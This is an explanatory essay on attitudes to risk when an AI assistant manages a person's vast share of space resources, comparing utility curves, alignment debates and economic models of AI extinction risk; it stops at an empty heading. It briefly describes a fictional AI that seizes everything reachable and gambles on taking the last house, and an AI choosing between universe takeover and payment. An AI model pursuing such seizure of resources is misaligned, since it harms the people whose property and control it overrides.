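# Attitudes to Risk When an AI Assistant Manages a Person's Share of Astronomical Resources

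## A person's vast share and the assistant that manages it

A person's attitude to risk is how much they must stand to gain before they will choose a gamble over a safe option. Anyone who manages another person's property, including an AI assistant, has to act on some attitude to risk. Suppose that AI systems far more capable than people have arrived, that things have gone tolerably well, and that a person, the principal, now owns a share of the resources of space and has an AI assistant manage it. Should the assistant accept a gamble that might multiply the share many times over but will probably lose almost all of it?

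Rules of thumb from personal finance give little help because they suit people who could run out of money for rent and food. The principal would still have enough for both, even after a loss.

### How large a share could be

The expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. The essay *If the stars were given out today* uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that life from Earth could still affect about 20 billion galaxies. The astronomy paper *A Map of the Universe* uses a figure of about 200 billion stars for the Milky Way. If the Milky Way is typical, the galaxies within reach contain 4 × 10²¹ stars, or 10²² to the nearest power of ten. Divided among 10¹⁰ people, somewhat more than are alive today, that gives each person 10¹² (a trillion) star systems.

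That is a generous figure. *A Map of the Universe* itself gives about 2 × 10²¹ stars that radio signals from Earth will ever pass, or 200 billion per person. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars, or 40 billion per person. Other civilisations could shrink the total much further. In the discussion *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, one commenter mentioned the economist Robin Hanson's theory that fast-expanding aliens may already be filling the universe, and the reply was to divide the total by a thousand or so. Even then, the principal would own at least tens of millions of stars.

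Equal division is only an illustration. Nobody has agreed to it, and current law does not provide for private ownership of stars. The Space Review's *The (not quite) definitive guide to the legal construct of "space resources"* explains that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is an obstacle to real property claims in space. An actual division might instead be based on existing wealth, auctions, or force.

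In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) supposes that an average star could sustain about ten billion biological humans. On that assumption, a full share could support 10²² people, and a principal who lost all but one star system could still support more people than now live on Earth.

### The running gamble

The running gamble is an offer in which the principal can keep one share for certain, or the assistant can stake it, with a 10% chance of ending with twenty shares and a 90% chance of ending with one star system.

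The expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Measured in shares, with one star system as a trillionth of a share, the sum is

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.000000000001 ≈ 2.

The gamble therefore doubles the principal's holdings on average. Someone who ranks gambles only by expected resources is risk-neutral in resources and accepts. They would also accept with a 6% chance of winning, since 0.06 × 20 is still more than one.

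A person who is risk-averse in resources prefers the less spread-out of two gambles with the same expected amount. If the prize were ten shares, the expected amount would be one share either way (ignoring the odd star system), so this person would keep the certain share, while a risk-neutral person would be indifferent. But the prize is twenty shares, which doubles the gamble's expected amount, and a mildly risk-averse person may find that good enough. The choice therefore depends on how risk-averse the person is, so predicting it requires a measure of their degree of risk aversion.

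The usual tool is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Expected utility theory ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of these numbers, whereas the risk-neutral person averaged the resources themselves. The numbers can represent the principal's own good, moral value, or what the principal would choose. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, so let one star system score 0 and one share score 1. The safe option then scores 1, and the gamble scores a tenth of what twenty shares score. The assistant should therefore accept the gamble if and only if twenty shares score more than 10.

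If twice the resources are always worth twice as much, twenty shares score 20 and the answer is yes. If they score 15, each extra share adds less than the first did, but the answer is still yes. If they score 3, the answer is no. The answer therefore depends only on a judgement about how much better it is to have twenty trillion star systems than one trillion.

Attitudes to risk matter most when a gamble can't be split into many smaller, independent ones, and this offer is all or nothing. Suppose the assistant could instead divide the share into a thousand equal parcels and stake each one separately at the same odds, with independent results. About a hundred parcels would win, give or take ten or so, and the principal would end with close to two shares. The chance of finishing below one share would be less than one in a million. Nearly anyone who wants more resources would accept that offer.

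### Where such gambles might come from

Some people who work on AI policy now plan for a future in which people own galaxies. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China hold back superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human minds, until 2040. It is meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its epilogue, claims on space are handed out. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* described the result as giving everyone, in expectation, a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, in tickets they can sell. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept the galaxy auctions out of the main text because it feared they would put off policymakers in Washington.

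Others think the whole picture is naive. In *On owning galaxies*, Simon Lermen attributes it to a lack of imagination about what superintelligence would do to human institutions, including property. Alexander replied in the comments that the survival of property rights is one of many possible outcomes, and a fairly natural one if AI systems keep following the specifications that companies write for them. That possibility is enough to make the question worth asking. The question is also somewhat urgent, since *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) lists the allocation and settlement of space among the things that could become effectively permanent once AI matches the full range of human abilities.

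The nearest real equivalent to the running gamble is a bet between owners. No one makes new stars, so one owner's winnings are mostly other owners' losses. If twenty people pool their shares and draw a single winner, each has a 5% chance of twenty shares, which is a fair lottery because the average outcome is the one share each person put in. To get the running gamble's 10% chance, the assistant needs an edge, such as worse-informed opponents or a prize that includes something still unclaimed. Rules could forbid such bets. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* proposes making shares inalienable, so that owners could not sell them or use them as collateral. It also warns that people who expect holdings to freeze at a certain date will make reckless bets before then.

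Settling space is also a gamble. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a race in which settlers burn up resources to push their probes closer to the speed of light, though it treats the size of the waste as uncertain. If somebody seizes a distant galaxy, the neighbours may not learn of it for millions of years. An assistant that launches early with a crude plan commits the person to that plan over distances where no correction can catch up with the probes, but if it waits for a better plan, it may arrive second.

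An assistant could also bet on physics, which takes nothing from other owners. *Forecast for the Next Eon* points out that the number of moments of experience a universe can hold depends on which cosmological model is true. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* concludes that eternal material life is implausible in any universe, but mentions possible ways round the limits, such as moving information into a "baby universe". A principal's assistant could use most of the share to look for a way round them. It would probably find nothing, but success could be worth far more than twenty shares.

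### Why obeying the principal does not settle it

In the running gamble, the principal may have no preference for the assistant to follow. They have never used up one star system, let alone a trillion, and have no experience from which to judge whether twenty shares score 3 or 15. This is a problem for the simple answer that the assistant should do whatever the principal wants. Many alignment researchers aim for such an assistant, and Paul Christiano, one of the best known, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that by alignment he means that an AI is trying to do what its user wants it to do.

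In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) describes a strategy for an assistant whose user hasn't worked out what they want, which is to get into a strong position in the world first and then ask the user. He imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and AIs with goals of their own control 1%. The AIs know what they want and the humans don't. Even so, he suggests, for any strategy by which such an AI could influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size may have a matching strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence", which people can decide how to use later.

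Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, objected in the comments on Christiano's post that an assistant that follows the user's wishes also adopts the user's mistakes. People plan badly compared with an ideal strategist who knows their true goals. An assistant that respects their errors will do much worse than one that works out their goals and pursues them directly, and hostile AIs can exploit the errors. Much of the potential value of the universe could be lost this way. Dai gave the example of a chess game against a superhuman program. A player may see that the opponent is taking the better squares but be unable to stop it without handing every decision to another program that plays purely to win and ignores the player's ideas about how to win.

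Christiano accepted part of this. He was particularly worried about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. But he had never meant for the assistant to follow hunches, such as a user's idea that car companies are profitable. He had in mind requests like making money and keeping the user in control of it. By "preferences" he meant what the user would prefer on reflection. If the user can see that other agents are gathering more useful resources, the assistant serves the user better by gathering those too. Another participant, riceissa, found this puzzling, since the user will disagree today with many of the views they would hold after reflection, and an assistant that pleases one version of the user is likely to upset the other. Christiano conceded that any particular process of reflection could go wrong, for example by producing a selfish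 person whose values oppose those of the person who began it.

Christiano's reply seems good enough when the assistant is only gathering resources. Every principal who prefers more to less ranks two shares above one, and an 11% chance of twenty shares above a 10% chance with the same consolation prize, so the assistant needn't know anything else about them. But when resources are staked, as in the running gamble, these principals will disagree, because some of them score twenty shares above 10 and some below. The phrase "more flexible influence" doesn't settle which of them is right. There is no neutral default either, since an assistant that maximises expected influence treats its principal as risk-neutral in resources, and one that turns down every gamble treats its principal as extremely cautious.

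This also bears on copying strategies. Christiano hoped that humans with 99% of the resources would keep 99% of the future *in expectation*. An AI that maximizes the expected number of paperclips would accept the gamble in the running example, because it doubles that number. If a person's assistant copies that strategy, the person keeps up in expectation but has a 90% chance of being left with one star system.

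The assistant can wait to ask the user, and the delay matters little on astronomical timescales. Christiano notes that astronomical events take millions of millennia, while present decisions shift the date of settlement by decades. Bostrom calculates that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. But an offer from another owner may expire before the user has finished thinking, and Dai added that some highly consequential decisions may have to be made early to be worth anything. Someone must also be able to answer when the assistant does ask. In a reply to comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its authors thought that AIs might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all problems of this kind, but agreed that making them so competent may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

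### Three questions inside one choice

A yes or no to the running gamble runs together three questions that have separate answers.

Value could grow with resources at different rates. Twenty shares might be worth twenty times as much as one, three times as much, or barely more.

Two people could agree that twenty shares are exactly twenty times as good as one and still choose differently because they disagree about how much risk itself matters. One of them might give the 90% chance of losing nearly everything more weight than it has in a plain average. Expected utility theory does not allow this extra weight, but some philosophers think it should.

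The answers that count could be the ones the principal would give today or the ones they would give after long reflection. The assistant and the people who would one day live in the share might also have their own views about what is good.

An assistant that knows only that its principal refused the running gamble can't tell whether to accept the next offer. Suppose the chance of winning rises from 10% to 50%. A principal who refused because twenty shares score only 1.5 should refuse again, since half of 1.5 is less than 1. A principal who thinks twenty shares are twenty times as good, and refused only because the chance of winning was low, might well accept.

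## Proportional, slowing and bounded value compared

For a principal who gives risk itself no extra weight, whether to take the running gamble depends only on the utility function. We can draw this function as a curve, with resources on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis. Four formulas cover most of the curves that economists and philosophers use. In each, w is the amount of resources and u(w) is its value.

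### Four formulas

Linear value is the simplest:

u(w) = w.

Every star system adds as much as the one before, whether it is the second or the trillionth.

Logarithmic value is

u(w) = ln w,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling adds the same amount, so going from one star system to two is worth as much as going from one trillion to two trillion. The curve has no ceiling, but it climbs very slowly.

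Linear and logarithmic value both belong to a larger family, which economists call constant relative risk aversion:

u(w) = (w^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ).

γ (gamma) sets how sharply the curve bends. At γ = 0 it is a straight line, and as γ approaches 1 the formula approaches the logarithm. When γ is above 1, the curve has a ceiling at 1/(γ − 1). With γ = 2, for example, the formula simplifies to 1 − 1/w, which never reaches 1 however large w becomes.

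The exponential bounded function is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw),

where a is a positive number. Its ceiling is 1. When w equals 1/a, the value is 1 − 1/e, or about 63% of the ceiling, and this amount of resources is the saturation scale. Twice the saturation scale gives 86% of the ceiling and three times gives 95%. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion.

The words "relative" and "absolute" describe how the amount a person wants to stake changes as they get richer. Suppose the assistant could choose how much to stake at the running gamble's odds, a 10% chance of returning twenty times the stake. A principal with logarithmic value would want to stake about 5% of whatever they own, so an owner of ten shares would stake ten times as much as an owner of one. A principal with exponential value would want to stake about 3.7% of the saturation scale, however many shares they own.

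### Why a curve that bends down means caution

A principal with one share is offered a coin toss that would leave them with either nothing or two shares. The average outcome is one share, which they already have. If their value curve gets less steep as their resources grow, the second share is worth less to them than the first, so they refuse to risk the first to win the second.

The graph shows the same thing. If a straight line joins the points on the curve for the two possible outcomes, the expected utility of the toss is the height of the line at its midpoint, and the utility of the certain share is the height of the curve directly above. A curve that bends down lies above any such line between its endpoints, so a certain amount always has higher utility than a gamble with the same average, whatever the outcomes and their probabilities.

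How much the person dislikes the gamble depends on how far the line lies below the curve. The usual measure of this dislike is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person likes exactly as much as the gamble. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026) proposes training AI systems to value their own resources along a curve that bends down. Its example is an AI that takes a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble is worth $50 on average, but its certainty equivalent for this AI is below $40.

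The utility curve describes choices between gambles and need not describe how keen someone is to have more. Suppose a person's utility rises more between $10 and $11 than between $1,000 and $1,001. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, this means only that they prefer an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001. It doesn't mean they will work less hard for a dollar once they are rich. So even if a principal is eager for more galaxies, an assistant can't infer that the principal would gamble to get them.

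### Curves that bend up

If the curve bends up, each share is worth more than the one before. The principal then prefers the coin toss to the certain share instead, and will give up some resources to take part.

Suppose that value doubles with every additional share. If going from nothing to one share is worth 1 unit, going from nothing to twenty is worth 2²⁰ − 1, or a little over a million. This principal would stake their whole share on a one-in-a-million chance of twenty, even though the bet would leave them with about 0.00002 shares on average.

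The essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes a fictional AI with a curve of this kind. The AI has taken over everything it can reach except one townhouse, whose owner has a bomb that could destroy the accessible universe. Its best plan for seizing the house has a one in eighty billion chance of working. The AI tries the plan because gaining the house would multiply its utility by more than eighty billion, and it loses everything.

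In the comments, one reader argued that such agents are no great worry because they will almost always keep gambling until they destroy themselves. Another thought their behaviour would be messier, since an agent that had already won everything could stop for lack of anyone to bet against, and one that believed resources were finite might act as though its utility had a limit. Neither point would reassure a principal whose assistant had adopted such a curve by mistake, because the first few bets would probably lose the share.

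A principal with linear value avoids the worst of this, since they refuse any bet that lowers their expected resources. But they accept every favourable all-or-nothing bet. If the gamble in the running example were offered again after each win, six rounds would leave them with a one-in-a-million chance of having more than one star system.

### The running gamble, curve by curve

A principal with linear value accepts, since the gamble doubles their expected resources, and would accept any chance of winning above 5%.

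Logarithmic value is easier to calculate in star systems. Twenty shares are 2 × 10¹³ star systems, which has a natural logarithm of 30.6, and a loss leaves one star system, which has a logarithm of 0. The gamble's expected utility is 0.1 × 30.6 = 3.06, compared with 27.6 for the certain share. The certainty equivalent is the number whose logarithm is 3.06, or about 21. This principal would swap the gamble for 21 star systems, even though it yields two trillion on average.

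That follows from the rule that every doubling adds the same value, even though it looks absurd. It takes about forty doublings to get from one star system to a share, but only a little over four to get from one share to twenty. The gamble therefore carries a 90% chance of losing about forty doublings and a 10% chance of gaining a little over four. The principal turns it down because losing would leave them with so little. They would accept the same odds if losing left them with 72% of the share.

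The principal becomes more cautious as γ rises, and accepts the gamble only if γ is below about 0.23. At γ = 0.5, where value grows with the square root of resources, the gamble is worth a fifth of a share. At γ = 2, it is worth 1.1 star systems, barely more than the consolation prize.

With exponential value, measured in shares and ignoring the odd star system, the principal accepts if

0.1 × (1 − e^(−20a)) > 1 − e^(−a).

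Solving this numerically shows that the two sides are equal when the saturation scale, 1/a, is about 11.7 shares. With a saturation scale of 5 shares, one share gives 18% of the ceiling and twenty give 98%, only 5.4 times as much, so the principal refuses. With a saturation scale of 20 shares, one share gives 4.9% of the ceiling and twenty give 63%, 13 times as much, so the principal accepts.

In the table, as before, one star system scores 0 and one share scores 1. A principal accepts the running gamble if the lowest chance in the last column is below 10%.

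| How value grows | Ceiling? | Score of twenty shares | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Lowest acceptable chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles with each share | No | 1,048,575 | 16.7 shares | 0.0001% |
| Linear | No | 20 | 2 shares | 5% |
| Square root (γ = 0.5) | No | 4.5 | 0.2 shares | 22% |
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | No | 1.11 | 21 star systems | 90% |
| γ = 2 | Yes | Barely above 1 | 1.1 star systems | Almost 100% |
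| Exponential, saturation scale 1 share | Yes | 1.6 | 0.11 shares | 63% |
| Exponential, saturation scale 20 shares | Yes | 13 | 1.3 shares | 7.7% |
| Exponential, saturation scale 100 shares | Yes | 18 | 1.8 shares | 5.5% |

### Having no ceiling is different from being bold

Whether value has an upper limit does not determine whether a principal accepts the running gamble. Logarithmic value has no limit, yet a principal who holds it refuses, while two of the bounded curves in the table lead to acceptance.

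The logarithm has no ceiling, but this makes little practical difference because the supply of stars is limited. A principal would need 10²⁴ star systems to score 2. By the largest estimate in the previous section, only about 4 × 10²¹ are within reach, and owning all of them would score 1.8. A principal with logarithmic value would therefore turn down an even chance of owning every reachable star system if losing meant being left with one.

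A bounded curve can lead to bold choices because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. With a saturation scale of 1,000 shares, twenty shares score 19.8, almost the same as under linear value, because the gamble covers only the first 2% of the saturation scale. On the largest estimate of the reachable stars, a thousand shares is only about a four-millionth of them, so value could have a ceiling and a principal could still act as if it had none in any gamble they are likely to meet.

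*Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI with an exponential utility function over dollars and a saturation scale of $1 million. The AI is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, so it is close to risk-neutral for sums of this size. But if it must choose between a 50% chance of taking over the universe and a 51% chance of being paid, it prefers the payment once the sum reaches about $3.94 million. With a saturation scale of $100, that sum falls to $394. Someone who saw only the first AI's thousand-dollar decisions could easily conclude that it was risk-neutral and badly mispredict what it would do with a galaxy.

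The same mistake is possible with a logarithmic principal. They would accept the running gamble's odds if only a thousandth of their share were at stake, and the bet would be worth 98% as much to them as to someone with linear value. They refuse only when the stake is a large part of what they own. If w includes everything in the universe, other people's shares included, their own share covers a very short piece of the curve, and they will value changes in it almost linearly.

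So an assistant needs to know where a bounded curve flattens and how much of the curve the gamble covers. The exponential function reduces this to a single comparison between the stakes and the saturation scale. But there is no reason to think that anyone's values follow the formula exactly. A real curve could be steep for the first few star systems and then nearly straight for a million shares, and the formula would not fit that shape.

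### Growth against extinction

The shape of the curve has mattered in a more immediate argument about whether to build advanced AI at all. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth.

In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. He made up the 1% for illustration. All the growth and risk arrive at once, and if humanity survives, people enjoy the higher consumption forever. The decision is how many years' worth of AI to use.

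One more year adds growth g and extinction risk δ. To compare them, Jones needs the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

where c is consumption per person and u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more of it. For the United States today he takes v to be about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. It pays to continue as long as the growth exceeds the risk multiplied by v, which means stopping when v(c) = g/δ. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that is when v reaches 10.

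As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less and staying alive matters more, so v rises, at a rate that depends on the utility curve. If utility is logarithmic, v rises by 4 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years of AI and carries a 33% total risk of extinction. At γ = 2, consumption needs to rise only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk. At γ = 3, the risk is 2%.

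The size of the annual risk matters as much as the curve here. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping point is v = 5, which the United States has already passed, so even the logarithmic planner should not use the AI at all.

In a second model, extinction is a single risk taken at the start, and the reward is 10% growth a year instead of 2%. Jones also tries immediate infinite consumption as the reward, and considers what happens if AI halves the death rate as well. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting in each case. Its first row uses γ = 1.01, which makes utility almost logarithmic.

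| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At γ = 2 or 3, ten per cent growth already takes people most of the way to the ceiling on utility, so infinite consumption adds little. If γ is 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics uses values of γ above 1.

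The last two columns show that a planner can be cautious about taking risks for extra consumption yet willing to take large risks for longer lives. The ceiling limits the value of extra consumption but not the value of extra years of life. A planner who would accept only a 1.9% risk for faster growth accepts a 27% risk if people also live twice as long. Giving more weight to the future widens the gap. With very little discounting, the planner with γ = 3 accepts less than a 1% risk for infinite consumption alone, and about a 91% risk if the death rate also halves.

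The journal version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. In slides for a later project, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones summarises the journal version's results as an acceptable risk of 33% with logarithmic utility and 2% or less at γ = 2 or 3. The figure for γ = 2 is lower than in the working paper, but acceptable risk still falls sharply between logarithmic utility and the bounded curves.

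Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a wider set of scenarios. They try values of γ from 0.7 to 2, which they consider wide enough to cover the reasonable empirical estimates, and prefer values above 1 because most estimates for individuals fall there. With a bounded curve, their planner may prefer to give up transformative AI altogether if the extinction risk can't be brought to zero. Only an unbounded curve can reverse that preference. A principal with any γ in their range would also refuse the running gamble, since accepting it requires a γ below 0.23.

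An assistant would be rash to settle the matter that way. Growiec and Prettner warn that their model uses one number both for how people spread consumption over time and for how much extinction risk humanity should bear, and that it isn't obvious the same number fits both. Applying that number to a trillion star systems is a much larger extrapolation, since the evidence for it comes from people with ordinary incomes.

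In Jones's first model with γ = 2, a year at today's average American consumption scores 6 and the ceiling is 7. As a rough calculation, suppose one star system lets the principal consume ten billion times as much. Their score is then within a ten-billionth of a point of the ceiling, and the other 999,999,999,999 star systems can add no more than that remainder. The principal still refuses the running gamble, but they would not accept even a one-in-50-billion chance of death to keep the whole share instead of a single star system. Anyone who thinks much more than this is at stake must either reject the curve or want the resources for something besides their own consumption.

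## What a person would use the extra resources for

A person with a trillion star systems may already have everything that one system can provide and still care what happens to the rest. They might want to use them to create happy lives, build monuments, or simply own more than a neighbour. The value of extra resources changes differently for each aim as the amount grows, so the person's attitude to a gamble depends on which aims the winnings would serve.

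### A model with two kinds of spending

Economists call a utility function quasilinear when it adds a part that bends down to a part that is a straight line. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the form

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is what a person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on moral aims. f bends down because each extra purchase for oneself adds less than the one before. g is at least roughly linear, on the view that saving a second life is worth about as much as saving the first. The person divides their total resources, w = x + y, so as to make U as large as possible.

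Suppose f(x) = ln x and g(y) = y/1,000,000, with x and y measured in star systems. This moral preference is weak, since a principal with one star system to live on cares roughly a million times more about a little extra for themselves than about the same amount for moral aims. But the value of extra personal spending falls as 1/x, while the value of extra moral spending stays at one millionth. The two are equal when x is a million, so a principal with a trillion star systems keeps a million and gives the other 99.9999% to moral aims. If the moral preference were a thousand times weaker, moral aims would still get 99.9%.

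With the resources divided in this way, the value of owning w star systems is ln w up to a million. Above a million it is

V(w) = ln(1,000,000) + (w − 1,000,000)/1,000,000.

The curve is logarithmic for small amounts of resources and linear for large ones. One share scores about 1,000,013 and twenty shares score about 20,000,013. The running gamble scores about 2,000,001, which is more than one share, so the principal accepts it. Their certainty equivalent is almost exactly two shares, compared with 21 star systems without the moral term.

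Suppose the same principal owns only a thousand star systems and gets the same odds, a 10% chance of 20,000 and a 90% chance of one. They would spend anything they won on themselves. They value the gamble at about 2.7 star systems, so they refuse it. They start to accept such offers only when they own about 11.5 million. Small decisions are again a poor guide to large ones, because in small decisions the principal is very cautious and spends nothing on moral goals.

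A principal whose moral preference is too weak refuses the running gamble. With this f, that happens when their own wants would take up more than about 4.7% of the share.

### What rich people do with their money

If the model is right, people should give away a larger fraction of their wealth as they get richer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) finds little sign of this so far. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence, because even a billionaire has far fewer resources than a star would provide.

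The very rich mainly keep their money rather than spend it on luxuries or give it to charity. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, Carroll (2000) looked for the reason in American household surveys from 1983 to 1995. People who save only for their own old age would be expected to spend down their wealth or exchange it for an annuity, which pays an income until death. The average household over 65 held about 55% of its wealth in annuities or its home, but the richest 1% held only 10% that way, and their wealth did not noticeably fall with age. Few were saving mainly for their children either. Only 4% of the richest households listed an inheritance among their five main reasons for saving, and rich people without children were no more inclined to spend their money in old age than those with children.

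Carroll concluded that the rich value wealth for its own sake, or for the power and status it gives them. His model adds a term for wealth to a term for consumption. This makes it much like the quasilinear model, except that the term that levels off slowly, the one for wealth, doesn't represent moral concerns.

A slowly levelling term should also make people bolder as they get richer. In *Portfolios of the Rich* (2000), Carroll found that the rich do hold much riskier assets than other people, especially their own private businesses. This could also be because bold people who got lucky are over-represented among the rich, or because entrepreneurs have to fund their own firms when outside money is hard to get. Carroll thought that the taste for wealth and the difficulty of raising money both mattered. The economists Wachter and Yogo reproduced the link between wealth and risky assets with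 a model in which households buy basic goods and luxuries. But even in their model, an individual household that gets richer may move a larger fraction of its money into safe assets.

### Personal wants with no natural end

Some of people's desires for themselves may never level off. Forethought describes a person who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, and another who values 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might want to collect galaxies, or to have more and more shrines to their own image.

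Long life is probably the most common of these wants, and it could scale almost linearly with resources. Someone who uses energy at a steady rate, and can store it, lives twenty times as long on twenty shares as on one. A principal who wants this accepts the running gamble for the same reason an altruist does.

Such a want can also crowd out moral spending entirely. A principal with two linear wants does best to put everything into the one that gives more value per star system. A collector who likes adding a star system to the collection slightly more than giving it to a good cause will therefore give nothing, however large the collection gets. The quasilinear argument shows only that most of the resources will go to whichever want levels off most slowly.

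### Competition for rank

The desire to be richer than other people is harder to place on a curve because it depends on what the others own. Suppose everyone has one share and the principal cares only about the fraction of people they outrank, with a tie counting as half. Keeping the share scores 0.5, winning the running gamble scores 1, and losing scores 0. The principal would need at least a 50% chance of winning to accept, and the gamble offers less, so they refuse. Further wealth adds nothing for this principal once they are the richest person alive.

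If the principal cares only about being the single richest person, a tie is worthless to them. They will accept the gamble at any odds, because losing would take away nothing they value. But if somebody else already owns thirty shares, winning twenty is worthless too, and the principal will look for a larger gamble.

One person's desire for rank can be satisfied, but *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that if many people each want to be the richest, their desires have no limit when taken together. Each gain by one person raises the amount the others need. For example, an assistant might stop at twenty shares because its principal was then the richest, but it would have to start again when a rival reached twenty-one.

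### Moral aims that are mistaken or finite

People can be wrong about what is good. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of people building endless temples to a favourite god. If each temple seems as valuable to the principal as the last, they will accept the running gamble as readily as someone with better aims. The mistake matters for risk if the principal might later notice it, because the value of extra resources may level off under the aim they adopt instead.

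Some good aims can be completed. A principal who wants to cure every disease, or to make every living person comfortable, could probably do so with a small part of one share, and sooner if others with the same aim pool their resources. Winning nineteen more shares would not further that aim. Aims that would benefit from twenty shares mostly involve making more of something, such as happy lives. The value of using extra shares to create more lives depends largely on whether a new life is worth less when it closely resembles lives that already exist.

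### The argument from variety

In Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, people learn that their world is a simulation running in 100 identical copies and that its operators are short of money. They can keep one copy for certain, or accept a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of copies is one either way, but Dai prefers the certain copy because extra identical copies seem to add little. One commenter thought this was ordinary risk aversion. Another replied that this would still not explain why the first copy is worth more than the hundredth.

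Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, applies a similar idea to lives and experiences that are similar but not identical. It places every possible kind of good experience on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each experience adds to the total at its own place and at places nearby. The value of each place rises with its total toward a ceiling it never reaches, and the value of the world is the sum over the whole map, minus a similar sum for bad experiences. In a toy version with nine kinds, a world that repeats one kind of life cannot score above 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

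The toy version uses the formula x/(x + 1) for the value of a place with total x. To apply it to the running gamble, measure x in shares. Suppose there are N kinds of life, too different to affect one another's value, and the principal divides their resources equally among them. Twenty shares are then worth

20(N + 1)/(N + 20)

times as much as one. With a single kind of life the figure is 1.9 and the principal refuses. With 18 kinds it is exactly 10, the break-even point, and with a thousand kinds it is 19.6. A principal who cares about variety can therefore be nearly risk-neutral as long as there are plenty of different lives still to create.

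This calculation assumes that one share is enough to bring the value of a kind of life halfway to its ceiling. MacAskill prefers a version in which value stays roughly proportional to the number of copies for much longer, and gives the example of a halfway point at trillions of trillions of trillions of copies, or 10³⁶. At 10²² people per share and a century per life, a share could support about 10³⁰ lives over ten billion years. Even if all of them were the same, that would be only a millionth of the number needed to reach the halfway point. But digital minds could be far more numerous and might reach it.

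The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that nobody benefits from variety. If every person in a varied world got the best life in it instead, each would be at least as well off as before, yet on MacAskill's view the world could be worse. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill replies that the same objection would rule out any value in art or nature beyond what people get from them. He also thinks most people would choose a variety of wonderful experiences over repeating their single best moment forever, even if they never got bored, and he sees no deep moral difference between variety within a life and variety across lives.

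*The Reified Referent*, a post that develops Thornley's objection, argues that valuing a pattern nobody experiences means inventing somebody to experience it. That seems a fair criticism of the comparison with a single life, since nobody lives through a varied galaxy the way a person lives through a varied life and remembers it. The comparison is more useful for the principal's own future. Someone who wants to live for a billion years may find that this desire levels off after all, if they run out of new things to do.

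### Where to count variety

One of Dai's commenters changed the example by supposing that someone else is certain to keep another 50 copies of the world running. Losing all 100 would then not end that world, which makes the gamble look more reasonable.

The value of extra lives in a share also depends on which lives the principal counts. If they count only the lives inside the share, each new life adds less as it fills up. If they count similar lives everywhere, including those that ten billion other owners create, the curve is almost straight over the running gamble, as it was when w included other people's shares. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, proved similar results for several other views, including some on which extra lives add less and less. When enough lives exist whatever anyone chooses, these views rank options almost as views that add up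 a separate value for each life do. Tarsney and Thomas suggest, with low confidence, that far more lives may exist beyond our reach than we could ever create within it. On MacAskill's view, though, distant aliens make no difference unless their lives resemble ours.

A reader pointed out to MacAskill that an infinite universe, if it is varied enough, already contains every possible kind of life infinitely many times, so there is nothing left to add. The draft accepts this for the simplest version of the view, under which variety would give the principal no reason to take or refuse the running gamble. MacAskill leans towards a version in which each new life still adds an infinitesimal amount.

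As a moral principle, counting only nearby lives looks arbitrary, since a life is no more original because its duplicate is far away. But a principal may want their own part of space to be varied, as a gardener wants a varied garden. That is a personal want, and additional resources can do less and less to satisfy it, regardless of what exists elsewhere.

### Different attitudes within one share

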